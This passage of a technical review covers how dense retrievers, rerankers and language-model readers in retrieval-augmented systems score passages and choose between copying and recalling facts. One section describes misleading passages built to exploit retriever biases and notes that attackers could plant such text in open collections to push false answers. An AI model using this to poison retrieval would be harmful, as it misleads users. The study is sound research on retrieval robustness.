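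More training questions don't always produce a better passage encoder. SQuAD has 70,096 training questions but only 3,247 distinct correct passages, compared with 58,880 questions and 30,466 passages for Natural Questions. When Li and colleagues trained on a random 40% of SQuAD, the passage encoder's average top-20 accuracy over the five datasets was 69.2%, slightly better than the 68.5% they got with all the data. They attribute this to many SQuAD questions sharing the same correct passage.

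### Short, early, literal and repetitive passages

Researchers can also learn what raises a passage's score by editing the passage and comparing the scores, without examining the retriever's internals. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, changing one property at a time. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the facts, so they knew which sentence contained the answer. In each of the four comparisons below, both versions of the passage contain the answer.

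| What differs | Version that tends to score higher | Version that tends to score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Only the sentence that says which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | Wonyong Sung's nationality at the start | The same sentence at the end |
| Wording | "Seyhun", as in the question | "Houshang Seyhoun" |
| Repetition | James Paul Maher's birthplace and two more sentences that name him | His birthplace and two sentences that don't name him |

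They tested six dense retrievers, including Contriever and Dragon+, with 250 questions per comparison, and reported the results as t-statistics:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference in score between the two versions, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, √n is about 15.8, so dividing t by 15.8 gives the average difference in standard deviations. When the question used the short form of a name, passages with that form scored higher than passages with the longer form. The t values ranged from 13.3 to 17.2, or about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

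Brevity, early position and literal wording had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. A fifth comparison replaced the sentence containing the answer with one that mentioned the same subject but not the answer. Most of the retrievers scored the version with the answer higher, but this effect was often smaller than the effects of length, position or wording. Without further training on labelled questions, Contriever scored the version without the answer higher on average.

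The position of information in a document affects retrieval even when length is controlled. Controlling for length matters because information can appear late only in a long document. Fayyaz and colleagues did this by moving a sentence within the same text. *PosIR* (2026) tested the effect more broadly by comparing documents of similar length, and found position bias across the embedding models it covered. The bias increased with document length. Most models favoured early text, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured late text, so encoding a passage as one vector doesn't necessarily produce a preference for openings.

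Training data is one possible cause of position bias. Chen and colleagues found that TAS-B's scores could fall as they moved an added word towards the end of a passage, and suggested that the model had learned this from MS MARCO, where titles come first. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) tests this directly by training retrievers on Wikipedia examples in which the relevant text is at the beginning, middle or end.

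### When several biases combine

Fayyaz and colleagues next compared a passage that contained the answer with one designed to exploit several biases at once. For a question about the publisher of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the misleading passage gives the game's name twice and then says its reviews were mixed. The correct passage says that Ubisoft published the game, but the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria appear both before and after that statement.

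The six retrievers scored the correct passage higher for only 0.4 to 2.4% of the questions. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, did so for only 7.6%, and ReasonIR, a much larger retriever, for 8.0%.

To estimate the damage to RAG, Fayyaz and colleagues asked two language models from 2024 to answer the question, giving them one document at a time. They also made a version of the misleading passage with a false answer. Five of the six retrievers always scored this version above the correct passage, and the sixth, Contriever, did so for 98.8% of the questions.

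| Document given to the language model | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| No document | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Misleading passage without an answer | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Misleading passage with a false answer | 32.0% | 30.8% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 34 points lower with the false passage than with no document. But the experiment gave the model only one passage. A real system usually supplies several, and the correct one might be among them.

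RAG systems now commonly rewrite a question before the search, which could change how much these biases matter. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) study how rewriting affects the same four biases. They say earlier research had not explored this effect.

### From a pair of passages to millions

A controlled edit is good evidence of what caused a change in score, because the rest of the passage stays the same. Whether the change affects the search results depends on the other passages' scores. If an extra word raises a passage's score from 70 to 74 and the 20th-best passage scores 73, the edited passage enters the top 20, but if the 20th-best scores 80, the reader receives neither version.

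Misleading passages like those in Fayyaz and colleagues' test are also much rarer in real collections. On ordinary searches of 105,925 documents from the same source, the six retrievers found 53 to 63% of the correct documents in their top ten, but in the combined test they chose the correct passage less than 3% of the time. The combined test is more relevant to collections where outsiders can add text, because an attacker could write such passages.

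How a system splits its documents also affects which passages score highest. DPR's passages are all about 100 words long, so a preference for short passages has much less effect than it would in a collection that mixes single sentences with whole articles. The answer's position in the passage can still matter, but the answer can't be more than about 100 words from the start.

Testing a retriever on pairs of one correct and one wrong passage can make it look better than it is. If each wrong passage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the correct one, the retriever would probably make no mistakes in a test with 250 pairs. But in a collection of 21 million passages, about 210 wrong ones would score higher, and the correct passage would miss the top 20.

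Looking closely at failed searches can show which biases matter in practice. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 failures by splitting the question and passage vectors into contributions from individual tokens, qᵢ and pⱼ, so that the score becomes a sum over pairs of tokens:

q · p = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · pⱼ

They linked 55% of the failures to long documents, 18% to literal wording, and only 3% to position, even though position had one of the strongest effects in the controlled pairs. Sixty cases are too few for precise percentages. A larger test could put edited passages into a full collection, run ordinary questions, and count how often the edits change which passages reach the reader.

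## How a reranker compares a question with a passage

A dense retriever compares a question with a passage only once, after compressing each into a single vector. A reranker takes both texts as one input: a CLS token, the question, a separator and the passage. In each attention head, token i then gives token j the weight

aᵢⱼ = e^sᵢⱼ / Σₖ e^sᵢₖ, where sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' hidden states, W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training, and d is the size of the vectors they produce. When i is in the question and j is in the passage, the dot product compares two words in context. MiniLM, a small reranker with 12 layers of 12 heads, makes 144 such comparisons for every pair of tokens. A classifier then turns the final hidden state of the CLS token into a relevance score.

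These comparisons depend on the question, so the system can't make them in advance. *MICE* (Vast, Morand and colleagues, 2026) reports that a MiniLM reranker on an older graphics card processed 267 passages per second, each 512 tokens long. At that rate, reranking a shortlist of 100 passages takes about 0.4 seconds, and reranking all 21 million of DPR's passages would take about 22 hours. DPR's passages are shorter and newer hardware is faster, but reranking the whole collection for every question would still be impractical.

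### From matching words to a score

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, traced how a MiniLM reranker trained on MS MARCO turns word matches into a score. Like Chen and colleagues in their study of TAS-B, they used pairs of passages that differ by one word. They added either "Quebec", a word from the question, or "Toronto", a related word, to "Quebec is a small city in Canada". They then used path patching to work backwards from the score and found three groups of attention heads.

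The first group of 13 heads, in layers 0 to 8, matches words. Suppose the question is "Where is Wellesley" and the passage is "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts". In these heads, "Wellesley" in the question attends strongly to "Wellesley" in the passage and weakly to "college". The heads' attention weights have an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity between tokens, compared with 0.13 for other heads. Lu and colleagues call the sum of a question token's weights over the whole passage a soft term frequency, in which a related word counts as a partial match.

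Replacing these heads' outputs with average values lowered the mean score of passages with an extra question word from 5.1 to −4.4. The paper doesn't report the effect of doing the same to 13 other heads, so some of the drop could come from general damage to the model.

BM25 gives each repetition of a word less credit than the one before, and the attention formula tends to do the same. Suppose each copy of a matching word contributes a to the sum in the denominator, and everything else contributes b. The total weight on n copies is then

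na / (na + b) = n / (n + b/a)

If a and b are equal, one copy gets a weight of 0.50, two together get 0.67 and three together get 0.75. Lu and colleagues measured a similar levelling off in most of the matching heads. A longer passage should increase b and so reduce the weight, much as BM25 corrects for length. Their evidence for this is inconsistent, because they write in the main text that attention falls when they add irrelevant sentences, but in an appendix that it rises.

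Information about word rarity comes from the embedding matrix, which holds the vector that each vocabulary entry has before the first layer. Lu and colleagues split this matrix into simpler parts:

W_E = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ contains one number per vocabulary entry, vᵢ is a direction in the hidden state, and σᵢ is the size of the part. In the largest part, the words' numbers in uᵢ correlate at −0.71 with their IDF, BM25's measure of rarity, so a word with a low number is usually rare.

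They then edited these numbers to test whether the score would change. For the question "computer science department number", one passage was the word "computer" repeated three times and another was "science" repeated three times. Making "computer" look rarer raised the first passage's score more than the second's, and making it look more common had the opposite effect, apart from small reversals at some edit strengths.

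Those passages are nothing like real text. In a second, more realistic test, Lu and colleagues inserted offensive words into ordinary passages and found 17,537 cases in which this significantly raised the score. Making the inserted word look less rare moved the altered passage below the clean one in 80% of cases. Even a very strong edit of this kind lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by only about 1.4%.

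The second group, heads 8.10 and 9.11, spreads the match signal from the rarest question words to the others. Every question token attends mainly to one or two rare ones, so "where" and "is" receive some of the signal for "Wellesley". BM25 has no equivalent, because it scores each question word separately.

The last group, four heads in layer 10, carries the combined signal from the question tokens to the CLS token. Head 10.1 attends mostly to rare question words and head 10.10 to common ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), Lu and colleagues report correlations between attention and IDF of 0.88 for head 10.1 and 0.21 for head 10.10. The same four heads had the largest effects whether the added word was "Quebec" or "Toronto", though these were larger for exact matches.

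### How close the circuit comes to BM25

BM25's full formula is

BM25(q, p) = Σₜ IDF(t) · TF(t, p)(k₁ + 1) / (TF(t, p) + k₁(1 − b + b · |p| / L))

TF(t, p) is the number of times question word t occurs in the passage, |p| is the passage's length, and L is the average length. The constants k₁ and b control the corrections for repetition and length. Lu and colleagues approximate MiniLM's score with

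score(q, p) ≈ Σᵢ (αᵢ rᵢ + βᵢ mᵢ + γᵢ rᵢ mᵢ)

For question token i, rᵢ is the token's rarity as encoded in the embedding matrix, and mᵢ is its match strength, a weighted sum of its attention to the passage in the 13 matching heads. The coefficients come from a regression. The last term multiplies rarity by match strength and corresponds to the product in BM25.

In Lu and colleagues' Wellesley example, the rarities are 0.06 for "where", 0.02 for "is" and 0.69 for "Wellesley", and one head's match scores for the same words are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3. Multiplying each word's rarity by its match score and adding the results gives about 0.95, of which "Wellesley" contributes 0.90.

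The approximation correlated with MiniLM's scores at 0.82 on MS MARCO pairs that were not used in the regression and had questions of up to five tokens. BM25 correlated with them at 0.42. The approximation therefore explains about two thirds of the variance in MiniLM's scores (0.82² ≈ 0.67). Lu and colleagues then fitted a separate regression for each question length on data from 12 other datasets, and the median correlation was 0.84.

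The approximation was less successful at ranking. Each method reordered BM25's top ten passages and was scored by nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top. The average score was 0.451 for the approximation, 0.510 for MiniLM and 0.527 for BM25 itself.

The comparison of correlations favours the approximation, because its coefficients are fitted to MiniLM's scores and its inputs include MiniLM's own attention weights. The good fit also doesn't show that MiniLM multiplies rarity by match strength, since a formula with only the α and β terms might fit nearly as well. Lu and colleagues don't report results for that formula. Their edits to word rarity are better evidence on this point, because the edits changed the scores in the direction BM25 would predict. The remaining third of the variance could come from other heads or from the feed-forward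 layers, which they did not analyse.

### The same route in three rerankers

In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues compared MiniLM with two other rerankers, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. The three models have between 33 million and 340 million weights. MonoBERT-base has as many layers as MiniLM but the same kind of pretraining as MonoBERT-large, which helps separate the effects of depth and pretraining. The team tested all three on four question sets based on MS MARCO, the training domain, and on six from other domains, including finance and biomedicine.

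To find the most important components, they used an attribution method like Reichman and Heck's, but gradually changed the input from padding to the real text instead of scaling up a weight:

Attr(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂t) dt, where F = σ(z₊ − z₋)

Here y is a component's value, and t runs from 0 for the padding to 1 for the real text. The scores z₊ and z₋ are for a relevant and an irrelevant passage for the same question, and σ turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. If y rises from 0 to 2 and each unit adds 0.1 to F, the attribution is 0.2.

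Eight of MiniLM's ten most important heads by this measure were among Lu and colleagues' 13 matching heads. This is good evidence that these heads matter, because one team used gradients on ordinary passages and the other used patching on edited ones. Vast and colleagues also found heads in all three models that attend more strongly between question and passage when the passage is relevant. Heads that match identical words tend to be in earlier layers than heads that match words with related meanings.

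They traced the route by blocking attention between parts of the input, starting with the first layer and then extending the block to higher layers. They also used an information bottleneck, which learns to block as much attention as possible without changing the predictions. With the learned blocks, nDCG@10 fell by at most 0.03 on any dataset, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The bottleneck was hard to tune for MonoBERT-large, so the results for that model are less reliable.

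Together, the methods indicate that information moves in a similar sequence in all three models. In the early and middle layers, the question and the passage exchange information in both directions. Later, the information gathers in the question tokens, and it reaches the CLS token mostly in the last few layers. In MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, blocking all information to the CLS token does little harm unless the block includes those last layers. This fits Lu and colleagues' circuit, in which the layer 10 heads get their information from the question tokens.

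The models complete the sequence differently. MiniLM seems to process the match signals in the question and passage tokens before passing them on, while MonoBERT-large moves rawer signals to the CLS token over several layers and refines them there. MonoBERT-base does some of both. MiniLM's most important components stay much the same outside the training domain, but those in the MonoBERT models vary from one dataset to another. A list of important heads from one model may therefore not apply to another, or even to the same model on another dataset.

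Vast, Morand and colleagues used this research to design a reranker that needs less compute. They first trained models with some routes blocked to see which routes a reranker doesn't need. The table gives nDCG@10 out of 100 for MiniLM and Ettin-32M, which is based on ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT.

| Attention blocked during training | MiniLM, training domain | MiniLM, BEIR | Ettin-32M, training domain | Ettin-32M, BEIR |
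|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 48.3 |
| From passage to CLS token | 64.0 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Also from question to passage | 63.0 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 46.7 |

The two blocked versions also restrict attention involving the separators, which accounts for 1.6 points of MiniLM's gain on BEIR.

A reranker can therefore learn to work almost as well when information flows only from passage to question. Ordinary rerankers have been found to use both directions, but retraining lets a network learn another way to do the same job. Ablations of trained models have given conflicting results on whether both directions matter. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (2025) confirms that the flow from question to passage is important but casts doubt on the importance of the reverse flow.

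If the passage's hidden states no longer depend on the question, the system can compute and store them in advance. One version of the new design then processed 1,130 passages per second instead of 267. It scored 1.6 points lower than the standard MiniLM reranker in the training domain and 5.7 points higher on BEIR. The corresponding Ettin-32M versions lost accuracy on both, so the recipe doesn't transfer fully to newer encoders.

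### Signs that a passage is irrelevant

BM25 starts a passage's score at zero and adds to it for each match with a question word. Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM may instead start with a high score and lower it when it detects signs of irrelevance.

They blocked all attention except the CLS token's attention to itself, then set that weight to different values between 0 and 1. For a question and an unrelated passage, MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.14 for MonoBERT-large and 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, whose predicted probability did not rise steadily. A version of MiniLM trained on wrong passages that were harder to rule out predicted "relevant" at every weight. This is weak evidence about how the models normally work, because the test used only one question and passage, and such extreme blocking never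 occurs in training.

Attention patterns on ordinary passages give some support for this. In MiniLM, heads 3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11 attend more strongly between question and passage when the passage is irrelevant, both inside and outside the training domain.

Leaked information is a simpler explanation for another result that seems to support the idea. MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking performance when Vast and colleagues set the CLS token's attention weights on all other tokens to zero. But they did this after the softmax, so the size of the remaining weight, on CLS itself, still depended on the question and passage. They acknowledge this leak.

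The idea is compatible with Lu and colleagues' approximation. If m is the strength of a match, from 0 to 1, then

−2 + 5m = 3 − 5(1 − m)

The left side starts with a low score and adds to it for a match, while the right side starts with a high score and subtracts from it for a mismatch. Both give the same final score, so we can't tell from a good linear fit which description is better.

Ablating the 13 matching heads lowered the scores, as expected if they supply evidence of relevance. Lu and colleagues' circuit includes none of the four heads that respond to irrelevant passages, but their test pairs differed by an added match, so they might not reveal heads that detect a mismatch. MiniLM could therefore use both matches and mismatches as evidence. One could test this by ablating the four heads and checking whether the scores of irrelevant passages rise.

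### Language models as rerankers

Many newer rerankers are large language models. RankLLaMA-7B, for example, is Llama 2 trained further to score passages. That training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small corrections to them. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) removed the attention corrections from some of the 32 layers to find out where they matter.

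With all the corrections, nDCG rose from 0.20 to 0.91 on 50 questions, each with one relevant passage and 99 random ones. Keeping the attention corrections in only six consecutive layers between layers 10 and 18 still raised nDCG by more than 0.4. However, every version kept the feed-forward corrections, which may account for part of the gain.

The attention corrections helped most in the groups of layers where training had most increased attention to rare words, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was also 0.92 for attention from passage words to identical question words, but only 0.37 for attention between identical words anywhere in the input. This pattern resembles BM25, which combines word matching with word rarity. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational, and the groups of layers overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than groups.

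General-purpose language models can also judge relevance without this training. In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a passage and a question and asked whether the passage answered the question, yes or no. For each of 100 MS MARCO questions, they ran the model once with a relevant passage and once with an irrelevant one that BM25 had ranked in its top 100. They patched internal values from the first run into the second and measured the model's output as the gap between its "yes" and "no" scores.

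Copying values had the most effect at the passage's position in the early layers and at the instruction's position in the middle layers. From layer 15, the effect moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer. The early effect is unsurprising, because the two runs had entirely different passages and copying early values at the passage's position restores information about the relevant passage's words. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B showed a similar progression, as did Llama on Natural Questions.

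Head 4 in layer 15 and head 1 in layer 31 had the largest effects at the last token. When Liu and colleagues decoded the output of the layer 31 head into words, "yes" or "no" consistently ranked first. Heads that carry information between question and passage, such as head 11 in layer 8, each restored only about a tenth of the difference between the two runs.

They next ablated 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, the 20 with the largest effects at each of four positions. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, for the relevance judgments, and nDCG@10 for reranking BM25's top 20 passages. In BM25's original order, those passages scored 0.51.

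| Heads ablated | Relevance judgments (F1) | Reranking (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 20 chosen at the passage | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 chosen at the question | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 chosen at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 20 chosen at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All 80 chosen heads | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Removing 80 random heads doesn't cause the collapse, so it depends on which heads are removed. But most of it comes from removing the 20 heads chosen at the last token, and those heads may help the model answer any yes-or-no question. Testing the ablated model on yes-or-no questions unrelated to search would show how much of the effect is specific to relevance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the chosen heads to be sufficient for the task.

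Some rerankers now use attention as the score, without generating an answer. In the basic method, which *HeadRank* (2026) describes, the reranker reads the candidate passages before the question, so that the question's tokens can attend back to them, and adds up the attention that each passage receives in chosen heads. This avoids the heads that only produce "yes" or "no", but someone still has to choose the heads. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) argues against using the same set for every search, because the useful heads can differ between questions.

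## When the reader recalls a fact and when it copies one

If a retrieved passage names Stockholm as the capital of Sweden and the reader answers "Stockholm", the reader may have copied the name from the passage or recalled it from its weights. Researchers have to change the passage or intervene in the network to find out which.

### What counts as a stored fact

The simplest evidence that a model stores a fact is a correct closed-book answer, meaning one given without a passage. The result can depend on the prompt's wording, so Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested each fact with three kinds of prompt and counted it as stored if any of them produced the right answer. Larger models usually store more facts. In the Pythia family, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that closed-book accuracy rose from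 13% in the model with 160 million weights to 53% in the one with 12 billion.

To look for the place where a model stores a fact, researchers often use causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" and gives that word a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts the probability to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy version again, but restore the original hidden state of one token at one layer:

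tracing effect = P(Seattle | noisy name, restored state) − P(Seattle | noisy name)

If the probability rises to 0.40, the effect is 0.399, about 43% of the probability that the noise removed. In practice, the researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer usually has little effect.

Two places tend to stand out, the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name and the upper attention layers at the position where the model produces its answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both in all four models it covers. A natural reading is that feed-forward layers look up the fact once the model has processed the name, and attention later carries it to the answer. The editing method ROME relies on this account and replaces a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer.

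### The dispute over locating facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the tracing effect at a layer barely helped predict how well an edit there would work. If tracing finds the layer that holds a fact, edits should work best at that layer. The paper tested 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly, using ROME to replace each fact with a false one at different layers. It then compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

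ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact without replacing it. In these tests, the choice of layer left much more variance unexplained, but tracing still accounted for at most another 3.2%. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a run, which may not be the best place to change it.

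The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording.

Other researchers proposed in 2022 that two to five feed-forward neurons, called "knowledge neurons", can account for a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same attribution method to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Because the method locates grammatical number as readily as facts about capital cities, its results are weak evidence that the neurons it finds hold knowledge.

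Niu and colleagues also checked whether ROME's edits carry over to statements that mean the same thing. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, a model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". An edit about who treats a toothache should also apply to tooth pain. ROME did poorly on both kinds of test, so after an engineer corrects a fact in a reader's weights, the reader may still get it wrong when the question is worded differently. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use instead of knowledge.

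Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found that setting the 20 highest-ranked "knowledge neurons" in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Several of these neurons were among the highest-ranked for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, so they probably don't hold particular facts. The result covers only one layer of a small, old model, and earlier layers might work differently.

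There is better evidence for neurons that identify a person or place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to a name in different prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for 99% of 200 well-known names was in the first six layers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut a measure of recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 and left recall of facts about Trump at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 names, suppressing the name's top neuron was similarly selective.

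They also did the reverse. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they replaced "X" with an average of many names' vectors and activated one person's neuron. A right answer then appeared among the five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong neuron. The model already got all these questions right when the name was present, and the effects were weaker in the six other models. One neuron that gives access to many facts about Obama works more like an index entry than a stored fact. To find passages about rare people, DPR also mostly needed to tell names apart.

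### Changing the answer in the passage

To test whether a reader copied an answer from the passage or recalled a stored fact, researchers replace the answer in the passage with a false one, making the passage "counterfactual". The reader has copied if it gives the false answer and recalled if it still gives the true one.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, applied this test to Atlas, a RAG model whose developers trained its reader and retriever together. They asked for the capital of Sweden and varied the passage:

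| Claim in the passage | Country named | Atlas's answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became the country's capital in 1634 | Sweden | Stockholm (0.84) |
| Milan became the country's capital in 1634 | Sweden | Milan (0.95) |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634 | None | Stockholm (0.51) |
| Milan has been well known there since 1634 | Sweden | Milan (0.98) |
| Milan has been well known since 1634 | None | Stockholm (0.67) |
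| Milan became the country's capital in 1634 | Italy | Stockholm (0.64) |

Atlas answered "Milan" only when the passage mentioned Sweden. It was most confident with a passage that never calls Milan a capital. In these six passages, the mention of Sweden mattered more than what the passage said about Milan, but six are too few to establish a rule.

To measure such shifts, Farahani and Johansson compared the probabilities of the two answers:

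Y = log [ P(false answer | passage) / P(true answer | passage) ]

Y is positive when the false answer is more likely. The total effect is the change in Y when the false answer replaces the true one in the passage:

TE = Y(false passage) − Y(true passage)

Suppose Atlas gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.84 and "Milan" 0.001 with the true passage, and "Stockholm" 0.01 and "Milan" 0.95 with the false one. Y rises from −6.7 to 4.6, so the total effect is 11.3. A reader that relied entirely on memory would have a total effect near zero.

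The indirect effect measures how much of this shift one internal value M can produce. They ran Atlas on the true passage, but copied in M from the run on the false one:

IE = Y(true passage, with M from the false passage) − Y(true passage)

If this changes the probabilities to 0.30 for "Milan" and 0.60 for "Stockholm", Y is −0.7 and the indirect effect is 6.0.

The researchers used about 1,250 questions covering 27 relations, such as capital and place of birth. They kept only questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without the passage, so the model could probably either recall the answer or copy it from the passage. Most of the passages were single sentences built from templates, such as "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm".

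### Evidence for a relevance check

In their first experiment, Farahani and Johansson replaced the true answer with a false one, as in the Milan example. Overall, Atlas relied much more on the passage than on memory. Total effects differed significantly between cases where Atlas copied the false answer and cases where it kept the true one, but largely because of how they sorted the cases, since they counted a case as copying when the false answer overtook the true one.

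Nearly all of the indirect effect was at the answer tokens, and almost none was at the tokens for the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("the capital of"). The two passages differ only in the answer, so an effect at those tokens is expected in the early layers. The more informative result is that the effect stayed there in later layers instead of spreading through the passage.

Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network contributed more than attention. When Farahani and Johansson held the feed-forward outputs at their original values, the effect of the answer's tokens fell substantially. Atlas has an encoder that processes the passage and a decoder that writes the answer. The researchers think the feed-forward layers convert the copied name into a form that the decoder can use, but they did not test this directly.

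The second experiment was about what leads Atlas to copy. Every passage now contained the false answer, and Farahani and Johansson added noise to the vectors for either the subject or the relation. The total effect is now the difference that the intact words make:

TE = Y(intact words) − Y(noisy words)

The subject and the relation mattered about equally, with a statistically significant difference of only 0.07 standard deviations. Restoring hidden states had the most effect at the noisy words in the early layers and at the tokens of the false answer in later layers. Farahani and Johansson interpret this as a relevance check followed by copying.

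The early effect is unsurprising, because the noise was added at those words. The move to the answer's tokens is better evidence. It means that the later hidden states of "Milan" carry information that depends on the words around it and makes copying more likely. Each sign of relevance could make copying a little more likely, without a separate yes-or-no decision.

The results don't show how often Atlas copies in ordinary use, because the researchers left out facts for which Atlas had no correct memory to set against the passage. They repeated the tracing with passages from Atlas's own retriever and again found large effects at the answer in the first experiment and at the subject in the second, but they used only passages that mentioned the subject and the answer once each. They also studied only Atlas, which had learned during training to handle poor passages. They acknowledge that an ordinary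 language model given a passage in its prompt may behave differently.

### Heads and neurons that favour one source

Later studies have looked for the components that influence whether a model recalls a fact or copies one. Some researchers have divided attention heads into "context heads", which promote the passage's answer, and "memory heads", which promote the stored one. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head can switch roles. They gave the model Gemma-2B a false capital, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph with supporting detail. The table lists the four strongest context heads in the single-sentence test and their effects on the probability of the passage's answer.

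| Head | Single sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads became memory heads when the passage was a paragraph. A head's output depends on what earlier layers write to the hidden states, so the same head can support either the recalled answer or the copied one.

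Interventions on several heads can also work against each other. With the coherent paragraphs, switching off the best single component raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues got better control by choosing heads whose effects were consistent across types of conflict, saving their outputs in one run and adding scaled copies in a second.

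Conflicts can also arise within a model's memory. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained GPT-2 XL on invented biographies, some of which gave conflicting facts about the same person, such as two different universities. Through the middle layers, the model's predictions grew more confident at the same rate as those of a copy trained without the contradictions. From layer 40 onwards, they became less certain. The researchers found no attention heads that resolve such conflicts in general.

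Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied "entropy neurons", which affect how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words but have only a moderate effect on their order. To find these neurons in the last layer, they measured how much of each neuron's output goes into directions that hardly affect the word scores:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

Here w is the vector the neuron adds to the hidden state, and V₀ holds the directions with little effect. If w is (3, 4) and the only such direction is (0, 1), ρ is 4/5, or 0.8. They chose neurons that had a high ρ and little effect on the variance of the word scores.

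They then gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could answer from the prompt ("Italy"), from its memory ("France") or from neither. In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 of the last layer's 8,192 neurons with their average values. This changed the source of the answer in 1.0% of cases, a higher rate than for nearly all of 100 random sets of neurons. In the other models, the rate was 0.1% to 0.5%.

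Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. Answers tend to change in the direction this predicts, but few of the changes are from memory to the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source changed to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Of the answers that had come from memory, only 0.5% did, compared with 0.9% for random neurons. Mistral-7B was an exception, with 2.2% compared with 0.6% for random neurons. In most of the models, then, entropy neurons have little effect on whether the answer comes from memory or the passage.

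### Steering between copying and recall

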